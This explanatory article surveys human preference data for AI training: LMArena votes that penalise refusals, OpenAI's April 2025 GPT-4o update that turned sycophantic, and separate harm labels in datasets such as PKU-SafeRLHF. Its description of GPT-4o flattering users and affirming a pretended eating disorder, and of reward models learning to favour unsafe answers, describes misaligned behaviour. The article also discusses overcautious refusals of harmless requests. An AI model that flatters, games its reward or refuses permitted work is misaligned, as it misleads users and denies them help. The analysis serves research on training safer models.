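Hosking and colleagues chose ten kinds of error in advance and measured how much each one lowered a response's score. That method can't find preferences nobody thought to look for. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues instead used a program to find the features, and applied it to LMArena votes and six other preference datasets. They presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

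They first converted each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, so that similar texts have similar lists. Subtracting one response's list from the other's gives a numerical description of how the two differ, but people can't interpret it. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses this difference into 32 numbers and then reconstructs it from them as closely as it can. For a typical pair, only about four of the 32 numbers can be nonzero. With this restriction, each number tends to represent one recurring difference, such as one response using bullet points. A positive number means that response A has more of the feature, and a negative number means that B does.

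The researchers still had to work out what each number stood for. They had GPT-5 read five pairs with large values and describe what distinguished the two responses. A smaller model then read 300 other pairs and judged which response fitted the description better. The researchers discarded the description if the smaller model's judgments did not match the numbers closely enough to rule out chance.

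Movva and colleagues call these features measurable preferences, meaning the ways in which the paired responses differ. They depend on how a developer produces the responses. Two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave people the same instructions to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and often differed in whether they engaged with a question at all. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with deliberately different values, and those differed more in what they recommended. If both responses in every pair contained equally bad fabrications, fabrication would not be a measurable preference, however carefully people voted.

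Expressed preferences are the features that also predict which response people chose. To find them, the researchers fitted this formula for each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. A positive β means that people tended to choose the response with more of the feature. The formula includes ℓ because refusals are usually short and people often prefer longer answers. Without ℓ, the estimated effect of refusing would include votes that a response lost because it was short.

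The researchers also converted each β into a change in win rate. This is A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature minus its chance when B has more, with the length difference held constant.

### Refusals and cautious answers

On LMArena, refusing the user's request had the largest effect of any feature, lowering the win rate by 31 points. Since the researchers had shuffled the order of the responses, this means a refusal would win roughly 35% of the time against an equally long response that did not refuse. The table lists some of the features most relevant to red flags.

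| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses cautious, noncommittal wording | −21 points |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |

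The paid labellers who compared responses for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset preferred those that refused violent or illegal requests, while voters on LMArena showed the opposite preference. Many developers mix the two datasets and so train their reward models on conflicting evidence about when to refuse.

The comparison is limited because the HH-RLHF features leave out much of what mattered to Anthropic's labellers. The LMArena features predicted votes almost as well as a reward model trained on the full text, with an AUC of 0.700 compared with 0.716 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The HH-RLHF features did much worse than a reward model (0.587 compared with 0.789).

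The 31 points also don't measure only a taste for dangerous content. The refusal feature was active in 16% of LMArena pairs, but a language model that looked for explicit refusals found them in only 8.8%. Some responses in these pairs may have been partial refusals or refusals of harmless requests, which voters have good reason to reject. Movva and colleagues confirmed that in the pairs with the highest feature values, one response refused a toxic request and the other often complied. In those pairs, voters almost always chose the response that complied.

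Even among these pairs, people could disagree about which response was better. In one, the winning response was a mock interview with the only survivor of a plane crash, who hints that she ate the other passengers. The losing response refused because the story implied harmful acts, and many readers would call that refusal overcautious. Other winning responses are much harder to defend, including a script that dwells on the bodily functions of an underage character.

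The result for cautious wording may matter more for fabrication, because a model can avoid sounding uncertain by inventing a source. If hedged answers lose votes, some honest admissions that a model doesn't know will lose votes too. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF could learn to avoid any uncertainty, even though the labellers may only have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible.

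Otherwise the study provides little evidence about false statements. The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. An embedding probably also can't distinguish a real citation from an invented one that looks real. The LMArena feature closest to a fabrication was a model claiming it could generate images instead of saying it couldn't. This lowered the win rate by only 3 points, which could easily be chance.

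### Voters who wanted the unsafe response

All these figures are correlations, which can mislead. In Community Alignment, for example, responses that mentioned environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Those responses tended to bring it up where it was irrelevant, such as when somebody had asked how to build a website. The people choosing didn't seem hostile to the subject itself, and three-quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject everywhere, because it can learn features that correlate with people's choices without causing them.

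Refusals could likewise lose partly because the alternative was more detailed or better written. But some evidence suggests that many voters wanted the unsafe content itself. When Movva and colleagues removed every pair with an explicit refusal, the penalty for avoiding sexual descriptions did not change. However, a separate feature, producing explicit or erotic content instead of refusing, raised the win rate by only 1 point. The features overlap, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

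Users' follow-up messages also indicate which responses they like. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied conversations from LMArena and from WildChat, a collection of everyday chats. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than prompts chosen at random. In the prompts the researchers read, users tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request. Many of the praised LMArena prompts were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and the praise was meant to encourage the model to go further. Most complaints, though, were about something other than refusals, which made up only about 2.5% of the LMArena responses and were about as common before complaints as before praise.

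A voter who asks for a prohibited story and picks the model that writes it has seen the flaw and likes it, which is one of the three ways a flawed response wins. Whoever uses the data therefore has to decide whether to accept the vote.

### Reversing 1,000 votes

Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on the pairs in which the refusal feature had its largest values, so that the refusal became the chosen response. They then trained a reward model on the altered votes and tested it with RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model has to give the best of four responses the highest score. Guessing would give an accuracy of 25%.

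| Training data | Accuracy on safety questions |
|---|---|
| Original LMArena votes | 8.9% |
| Guessing, for comparison | 25% |
| 1,000 votes reversed | 46.2% |

A reward model that had learned nothing about safety would score about 25%, so a score of 8.9% suggests that the original votes taught the reward model to favour unsafe responses. Reversing the labels raised safety accuracy by about 37 points, while results on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within statistical error. The two LMArena releases contained around 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so the researchers probably changed only a small part of the training data.

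The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain why so few labels could have such a large effect. If refusals lost 95 out of 100 similar comparisons, a reward model that fitted the votes would score them about three points below their rivals, or about three points above if the labels were reversed. Deleting the pairs would remove the evidence against refusals without adding any in their favour. Movva and colleagues did not test deletion, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reversing the votes and how much from no longer training on the originals.

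The corrected reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. It was also small, at about 3 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter version was no better at predicting people's choices, but the researchers did not repeat the safety test with it. They also did not use the corrected reward model to train a chatbot. Such training might have made a chatbot safer, or it might have made it refuse innocent requests more often. The paper does not measure those refusals separately.

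Reversing the same 1,000 votes also moved 16 of 30 models on the leaderboard by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A gain of that size would raise a model's expected win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 66%. A model that refuses dangerous requests can therefore score considerably lower on LMArena than it would if those votes were reversed.

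The method works for refusals because a program can recognise them from the text and the developer has already decided that refusing was right. Anyone who disagreed about the plane crash story would want to leave that vote unchanged, but the researchers chose pairs by the size of a number without judging each one. To reverse votes for fabrications in the same way, a person or program would first have to check the claims to find which response contained one.

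### Surge AI's audit

The best-known figure on LMArena voters and factual errors comes from Surge AI, which reviewed 500 LMArena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge published the result in a post titled *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, which Plushcap, an index of company blogs, dates to 1 December 2025. Surge sells human labelling to AI developers, and Plushcap lists an earlier Surge post about how Anthropic uses its services to train and evaluate Claude. Surge therefore stands to gain if developers stop trusting volunteers.

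Surge gives two examples. In the first, voters preferred a response claiming that Dorothy says a particular line in *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City over one that correctly placed the line at her arrival in Oz. In the second, the winning response claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a baker who believed the answer would have nearly twice as much batter as the round pan could hold.

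Both are clear errors that the voter missed or ignored, but two examples can't show how common such votes are. Surge does not explain how it selected the 500 votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers knew which response had won, or how it treated ties. It also claims, without giving data, that voters spend about two seconds reading. Nobody appears to have checked the audit independently.

The 52% disagreement rate is surprisingly high. If every vote was for A or B and the votes had no connection with Surge's own judgements, the two would differ about half the time, and 500 votes are too few to distinguish 52% from that. In the early projects that Casper and colleagues cite, labellers disagreed with one another or with researchers on only 23% to 37% of comparisons. LMArena votes also aren't random, since Movva and colleagues could partly predict them from a handful of features. Surge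 may have picked an unusually difficult or badly judged set, or counted ties as disagreements. Voters may also have chosen on grounds that Surge's reviewers disregarded, such as formatting. Without a description of the method, the 52% should not be read as the share of votes that reward a false answer.

### LMArena's controls for style

LMArena does not seem to have replied to the audit directly, but it had already responded to the general complaint that voters reward appearance. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features of style to the site's ranking formula: the length of a response and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The formula becomes

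P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + γ₄x₄)

where s_A and s_B are the scores of the two models, each x measures how the two responses differ in one feature of style, and each γ measures how strongly that feature attracts votes. If a model wins mainly because it writes long answers, the formula credits those wins to length and gives the model a lower score.

The length difference is divided by the combined length of both answers, so an extra 20 tokens counts for much more when both answers are short. The result is about 0.02 (20/1,020) for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and about 0.33 (20/60) for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

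Length had the greatest influence of the four. When the formula included all four, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. In 2025, Arena extended the method to emojis and tone, using a Gemini model to classify how positive each response sounded. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that dropped once the formula accounted for tone. Surge accuses Meta of having tuned that version for the leaderboard.

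These controls address part of Surge's criticism, but they can't detect errors. Suppose two models write equally long answers in the same format and tone, and one invents a medical trial. Every x is then zero, so if voters prefer the answer with the trial without looking it up, the formula credits the win to the model that invented it. The controls could also deny a model credit it deserves. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. They describe their analysis as observational and say they hope to run randomised trials of how length and formatting affect votes.

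The correction changes the ranking but not the votes. A reward model trained on the published votes therefore still learns from any choices that voters made because of an emoji, unless the developer corrects for them during training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It rolled out an update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In one test, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry. ChatGPT supplied lines that celebrated the hunger, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

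By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A longer post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, described how that happened.

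OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

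An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 2 points and a flattering one 1 point, while the thumbs signal gives the candid answer 0 and the flattering one 2. If only the main signal counts, the candid answer wins 2 to 1. If the main signal counts for 60% and the thumbs signal for 40%, the candid answer gets 1.2 points and the flattering one 1.4. Training would then make the flattering answer more likely, even though the main signal is as accurate as before.

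OpenAI has not published the real weights, and its posts leave some doubt about how much the thumbs signal contributed. In the second post, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses, likely amplifying the shift". The post reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

One advantage of thumbs ratings over preference comparisons is that users can report a problem with a single response without seeing a better one. OpenAI found thumbs-down ratings useful for this reason. But users give a thumbs-down only for faults they notice and mind. Someone who enjoys having a reckless plan praised has no reason to complain, and someone who receives an invented reference may never find out.

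### Why the testers' warning did not stop the launch

OpenAI's checks before launch included automated evaluations, safety tests, a trial with a small number of users and hands-on sessions with experienced staff. The automated evaluations generally looked good. Participants in the user trial seemed to like the new version, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct comparisons between responses and how much they used the model.

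Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about its tone and style. Nobody specifically reported sycophancy, although these testers knew OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, which explicitly discourage it. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had yet become a test that a model had to take before release.

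OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable user data and testers' vague impression that the model was slightly odd. It followed the user data and released the model, which it later called "the wrong call". The decision is more understandable because, as the AI newsletter Interconnects pointed out, strange models are common during development, it can be very hard to tell what is off about one, and relying on such judgements feels risky. Holding back every model that a tester found slightly odd might mean releasing very few.

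The company could have noticed that the user trial did not provide independent evidence, because the update had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and the trial then measured its success partly by thumbs ratings. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of candour would probably do well in such a trial. Wen and colleagues similarly found that labellers approved more of a model's answers after it was trained, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The expert testers judged by a different standard, so their opinion deserved more weight than their small number suggested.

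The safety tests were unlikely to catch the problem either, because they focused on harm that malicious users might cause and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The April update agreed too readily with ordinary people, many of whom wanted personal advice. OpenAI said it had not paid enough attention to that use.

### What OpenAI changed

The first post promised changes to training. OpenAI would revise how it used feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and alter its training methods and the model's standing instructions to steer it away from sycophancy. The second post concentrated on the decision to launch:

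| Before the April update | What OpenAI promised afterwards |
|---|---|
| No specific test for sycophancy before release | Sycophancy tests as part of the release process |
| Good user numbers could outweigh testers' doubts | Doubts about behaviour can block a launch even when the numbers look good |
| Tests for hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress | Hallucination, deception, reliability and personality can each block a launch |
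| A trial with a small number of users | In some cases, an additional early test with volunteers who give direct feedback |

The change on hallucination is the most relevant to fabricated facts. Under the earlier process, OpenAI could have measured an increase in fabrications and launched the model anyway, because hallucination tests did not normally block a release. Now that they can, OpenAI could hold back a model even if users like it, provided the tests detect the fabrications.

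Giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction is a less certain remedy. It could help with flattery, which people may tire of, or with bad advice that they come to regret. It would do little about an invented citation that the user never checks, because that user could stay satisfied.

Both posts are OpenAI's account of its own mistake. They contain no figures from the user trial, such as how many people took part or how strongly they preferred the new version, and they omit how many testers objected. OpenAI also made its promises within a week of the withdrawal, before it could know whether the new process would catch the next such model.

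## Labelling harm separately from helpfulness

A vote on LMArena combines usefulness and safety, so a dangerous response can win by being useful. Several teams have tried to prevent this by asking labellers about harm separately. In 2022, DeepMind had labellers check its chatbot Sparrow against one specific rule at a time. In 2023, Meta's labellers for Llama 2 chose the better of two responses and also recorded whether both, one or neither was safe. For BeaverTails, a dataset from the same year, labellers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

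A separate question about harm is not enough if it only asks which response is worse. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset from 2022 has this problem.

### The less harmful of two responses

For the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into giving harmful responses. They then compared two responses and picked the more harmful one, ignoring everything else. The dataset records the other response as preferred. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

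In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the 42,000 preferred responses and sorted them into three groups.

| Group | Share | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Declined for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Wrote nonsense, repeated the question or failed to understand it |
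| Harmful | 43.7% | Answered the harmful request or expressed harmful opinions about minorities |

Over two-fifths of the responses that the dataset presents as the harmless choice were therefore harmful. A reward model can still learn correctly from a pair with a harmful preferred response that the other response is worse. The greater risk comes from a common training recipe, which Chehbouni and colleagues also used in their experiments. The developer first trains the model to imitate the preferred responses, then trains it on the comparisons. In the first step, the model learns to imitate the harmful responses along with the acceptable ones.

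The exact shares depend on the auditors' judgement. Some crowdworkers asked innocent questions, such as what the reader would write with alphabet soup, and the auditors' definition of "acceptable" doesn't clearly cover ordinary answers to them. The 11.8% may therefore be a little low.

Chehbouni and colleagues conclude that labellers preferred the harmful responses only because the alternatives were worse. That is probably true in most cases, but some may be labelling mistakes. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. They also had GPT-4 Turbo judge which responses were helpful and harmless. It agreed with the human labeller on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of those the reward model ranked wrongly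 both times. Some of the human labels in the second group are probably wrong or arbitrary, although the two models could also share a bias. The figures also cover the helpfulness part of the dataset, so they aren't an error rate for harm.

### Two comparisons and a safety label

PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that a team led by Peking University presented at the language research conference ACL, adds the label that HH-RLHF lacks (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025). It contains 265,000 responses to 44,600 prompts, and 166,800 pairs of responses with preference labels. A language model wrote most of the prompts, following instructions to break a written safety rule. About half of the responses are unsafe, far more than one would expect in ordinary use.

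The team employed 28 full-time labellers. They first judged each response separately, marking it safe or unsafe and recording the kind and severity of harm it could cause. They then compared the two responses to each prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The dataset also includes a single overall preference for each pair, so that researchers can compare this approach with separate labelling.

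The 19 categories of harm include violence, drugs, cybercrime, privacy violation, psychological harm and animal abuse. A response is safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. Labellers judged the risk of the question and response together, so a refusal to help with a poisoning is safe even though the question was not. Some categories overlap, especially economic crime and white-collar crime, and labellers did not always choose the same ones.

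The three levels of severity depend on how many people the harm could affect and who would have to deal with it:

| Severity | Definition | Example for privacy | Share of unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight or local harm that breaks no law and that people can deal with themselves | Accidentally revealing a friend's contact details | 13.5% |
| Moderate | Serious harm to individuals, possibly including death, that needs professional or government help | Disclosing somebody's health records | 72.5% |
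| Severe | Large-scale harm that needs national or international resources | Leaking millions of people's records | 14% |

These levels suit crime and public safety better than personal advice. Advice that leads one user to take a fatal dose of a painkiller would count as moderate harm, the same level as a small data breach. The guidelines are also inconsistent. In one worked example, a response tells a student to beat a classmate with an iron rod, and the guidelines classify this as minor harm because the injuries are unlikely to be life-threatening. But such an attack is a crime, and minor harm is supposed to break no law.

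None of the 19 categories covers false information as such. Labellers consider accuracy when they compare helpfulness, and they put it ahead of how informative a response is and how well it follows instructions. The guidelines tell them to look up objective facts and to set aside questions that need expert knowledge. If both responses to a prompt are inaccurate, labellers mark the pair as invalid. The dataset therefore records when both responses are dangerous, but not when both are inaccurate. If both cite the same nonexistent trial and the labeller notices, the pair is dropped, and the reward model isn't trained on any label that marks the citation as wrong.

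### What each label records about one pair

A response pair from Ji and colleagues shows why all these labels are useful. The prompt asks for the most effective way to break into a government database and steal classified information. Both responses recommend deceptive emails, and Response A also describes what an intruder could do next.

| Label | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
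| Severity | Severe | Severe |
| More helpful | Yes | No |
| Less harmful | No | Yes |

If labellers could only choose the better response overall, their choice wouldn't show when both responses were dangerous. Suppose responses A and B both explain how to commit a crime, and A gives more detail. Choosing A for its detail would train the reward model to prefer fuller instructions for a crime. A label preferring B would look the same as one preferring the better of two good recipes.

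Comparing the answers separately on helpfulness and harmlessness reveals part of the problem, because A wins the first comparison and loses the second. But the harmlessness comparison still makes B look like the good response, as it would in HH-RLHF. Only the safety labels show that a model should give neither answer.

Unlike OpenAI with its flags for InstructGPT, Ji and colleagues train on their safety labels. They use the helpfulness comparisons to train an ordinary reward model and the harmlessness labels to train a cost model, which gives each response a cost C. A positive cost means the response is unsafe and a negative one means it is safe. To make the sign meaningful, they add a term for each response to the usual comparison loss:

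−log σ(s × C), where s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one

Suppose one cost model gives the two hacking responses, A and B, costs of 2 and 1, and another gives them −1 and −2. In both cases A costs one point more than B, so the comparison loss is 0.31 for both models, and comparisons alone can't show which is right. The added terms total 0.13 + 0.31 = 0.44 for the first model, which correctly treats both responses as unsafe, and 1.31 + 2.13 = 3.44 for the second, so training strongly favours the first. The safety labels thus determine the constant that comparisons leave open. A yes/no label for fabrication could do the same for invented citations.

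The language model then trains on both scores. In simplified form, each response earns

(reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ)

where λ is the weight on safety. Training raises λ while the model's responses are too harmful and lowers it once they are safe enough. For example, suppose the detailed hacking response has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a refusal with an explanation has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. If λ is 0.25, the hacking response earns 2 points and the refusal 1.2. If λ rises to 1, the hacking response earns 0.5 and the refusal 1.5, so training now favours the refusal. The developer doesn't have to guess the right weight in advance, but the method still relies on the cost model recognising the danger.

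### GPT-4's part in the labelling

Ji and colleagues had found in earlier projects that labellers were inconsistent even after extensive training, so they had GPT-4 judge each response first. Labellers then saw GPT-4's verdict and reasoning beside the response and decided whether to accept them.

GPT-4 also inspected 20% of each finished batch. The batch passed if at least 80% of the sample was acceptable, and otherwise went back for relabelling. A human quality team then checked 10% against a standard of 85%, and the researchers did a final check.

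| Agreement with | Labellers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.3% | – |
| Quality team | 85.1% | 84.1% |
| Project manager | 84.9% | 83.7% |
| Researchers | 83.8% | 86.2% |

These figures are higher than those from the early preference projects that Casper and colleagues cite, but Ji and colleagues do not say which of the many labels the figures cover. If they cover the choice between safe and unsafe, and about half of the responses are unsafe, two people guessing would agree half the time, and 82.3% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.65.

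The labellers' agreement with GPT-4 is also not independent, because they saw its verdict before giving their own. If GPT-4 overlooked a dangerous instruction and the labeller trusted it, the two would agree on a wrong label. Relabelling failed batches would also raise agreement. Ji and colleagues did not have a second group label the same responses without GPT-4, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 helped labellers catch more dangers or mainly made them give the same answers.

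The labels seem consistent enough for a program to learn. Ji and colleagues trained a filter on them that found 94% of the unsafe responses in a test and wrongly flagged about 8% of the safe ones. It was much worse at judging severity, giving the right level to only 64% of the severe cases and 47% of the minor ones. But the test measured the filter against the dataset's own labels, so if the filter flagged a danger that GPT-4 and the labellers had both missed, that would count as an error.

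### Results after training

To test the labels, Ji and colleagues trained three versions of Alpaca, a family of small models built on Meta's Llama. They used the single overall preferences in one set of experiments and the separate labels in another. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each trained model beat the same model before this training.

| Model | Single preference: helpfulness | Single preference: harmlessness | Separate labels: helpfulness | Separate labels: harmlessness |
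|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 86.1% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 88.6% | 87.4% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 86.8% | 87.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels gave better results in every case, though for Alpaca 1 the gain in harmlessness was only 0.4 percentage points. The improvement in helpfulness is encouraging because it indicates that the models did not become harmless by refusing everything.

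However, the experiments changed the training method as well as the labels. The models with single preferences went through ordinary RLHF, while those with separate labels used the method with a cost model and an adjustable λ. Some of the gain could come from the training method or from having a second model to score responses. Ji and colleagues also don't specify whether people or models judged these comparisons. If their own reward and cost models did, the results would partly show that training had raised the scores it was designed to raise.

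The harmlessness results are relative too. A model that beats its predecessor 94% of the time is less harmful, but the figure doesn't measure how many of its responses are still unsafe. The cost model could help estimate that number. When Ji and colleagues asked people to grade the safety of individual responses, the cost changed sign at roughly the point where people began to call a response unsafe.

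Training on PKU-SafeRLHF also produced better results than training on BeaverTails, which has the same kind of separate labels, but made by people alone. With BeaverTails, the trained Alpaca 2 was less harmful than the original in only 63.8% of comparisons. GPT-4's help with the labelling may not explain the difference, because the two datasets also have different prompts and responses.

### Do labellers judge harm consistently?

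A yes/no label for harm is useful only if labellers apply it consistently. One way to check is to give them the same item, or two nearly identical ones, at different times, but few datasets allow this.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated judgments in two existing datasets. In PRISM, whose contributors scored chatbot responses during conversations, they found 44 cases where the same person scored a model's identical responses to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so the cases can't show how often people score inconsistently.

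Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence on harm comes from PluriHarms, a dataset that Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built to study disagreement. A hundred people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a request for help with child trafficking). The prompts are users' requests rather than models' responses, and Li and colleagues deliberately included many borderline ones. No prompt appears twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs that ask for essentially the same thing in different words.

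| Subject of the two prompts | Labellers whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 22.2% |
| Running a nuclear reactor past its safety limits | 24.2% |

One labeller rated one of the reactor prompts 100 and the other 0. Wording also seems to have influenced labellers as a group, because the two prompts' average ratings were 79.6 and 64.7. A developer who used a single labeller's rating could therefore get a very different label depending on how the user phrased the request.

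Three pairs is a small sample, and a single researcher judged them equivalent. The two prompts about apps differ slightly, since one includes a statement that the researcher won't exploit the weaknesses. Even so, it is hard to justify rating one of the reactor requests completely harmless and the other as bad as child trafficking.

### The inconsistency ratio

Ghafouri and colleagues wanted a measure that covered more of the prompts, so they had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each labeller and each theme with at least five prompts, they then calculated:

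inconsistency ratio = variance of the labeller's ratings within the theme / average variance in random groups of the same size from that labeller's ratings

Variance measures how widely numbers are spread. A ratio near 0 means the labeller rated everything in the theme similarly, and a ratio of 1 means the ratings varied as much as the labeller's ratings of randomly picked prompts. Dividing by the variance in the labeller's own random groups adjusts for some people using more of the scale than others. Most labellers had an average ratio below 1.

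Labellers with higher ratios tended to rate prompts as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between a labeller's ratio and average harm rating. The half with the lower ratios gave ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm labels too permissive, and that treating all labellers equally therefore gives too much weight to unstable, lenient judgements.

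The main weakness in this argument is that the ratio doesn't compare repeated judgements of the same thing. Prompts in one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues wrote variants of each original prompt at 11 levels of harm, from innocent to clearly dangerous, before selecting the final 150. A labeller who gives a question about preventing self-harm a 10 and a request for encouragement to self-harm a 90 may be right about both, but the difference raises the ratio. A labeller who gives every prompt that mentions self-harm a 90 has a ratio of zero for that theme and looks consistent. Some labellers with low ratios may therefore be strict because they react to the subject and pay little attention to the request.

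The scale's upper limit could also create part of the correlation. The following invented example has ten prompts in two themes. The strict labeller sees the same differences between prompts as the lenient one but rates each prompt 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100.

| | Dangerous theme | Milder theme | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient labeller's ratings | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | |
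| Lenient labeller's ratio | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Strict labeller's ratings | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | |
| Strict labeller's ratio | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

In the dangerous theme, the strict labeller can't rate anything above 100, so the ratings bunch together there and the ratio falls by more than half. In the milder theme, the ratio rises because the ratings are as spread out as before, while the labeller's ratings overall are less spread out. The average ratio hardly changes. A ceiling could therefore explain much of the correlation only if most themes in the analysis were rated near the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues could test this by leaving out the most dangerous themes or by including only labellers who rarely used the highest ratings, but they report no such test.

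### What filtering changes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To simulate projects that can afford only a few labels, they repeatedly drew five labellers for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50.

Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain how they reached 18.6%, and their appendix gives different numbers. Compared with drawing from all the labellers, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine the two experiments. But the 11 reversals came from keeping the less consistent labellers, so they can't be an effect of removing them, and 11.3% seems the better estimate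 of what the filter did.

Even that figure needs a comparison, because with so many borderline prompts, two random groups of five labellers would often reach different verdicts. Removing a random half of the labellers might also have reversed some majorities. And since the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher, their panels would probably push some prompts over the threshold of 50, whatever the reason for their strictness.

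A bigger difficulty is that PluriHarms has no reference label for harm. If a filter changed the answer to a question about a drug dose, a developer could check the new answer against a medical source. No comparable source can settle whether a borderline request deserves a 45 or a 55. The reversed verdicts therefore show that the choice of labellers matters, but not that the filtered panel was right.

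Filtering might also remove people with a considered view. Someone who thinks adults should be free to ask about drugs, but objects strongly to requests for help selling them to children, would give widely varying ratings within one theme. A developer who dropped such labellers would get a stricter panel, and a model trained on its labels might refuse more innocent requests. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering by this measure improves a reward model.

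A developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting a particular type of person either. Age, sex, education, income, politics and several psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in the inconsistency ratio. Traits predicted the ratings themselves slightly better. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while men and people with more education or more liberal politics tended to rate them as less harmful. These and other traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or about 7% counting combinations of traits, while the content of the prompts explained 27%.

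Repeating identical items is a better test of consistency, because a labeller who changes their answer can't be responding to a difference between prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each labeller 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between, and repeating at least 15 to 20 items per person. In their example, 10,000 labels at $0.50 each cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250.

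This test needs no reference labels, so developers can use it for harm as well as facts. But it can't find errors that a labeller makes every time, so someone who always overlooks dangerous drug combinations would still get a perfect score.

### When disagreement carries information

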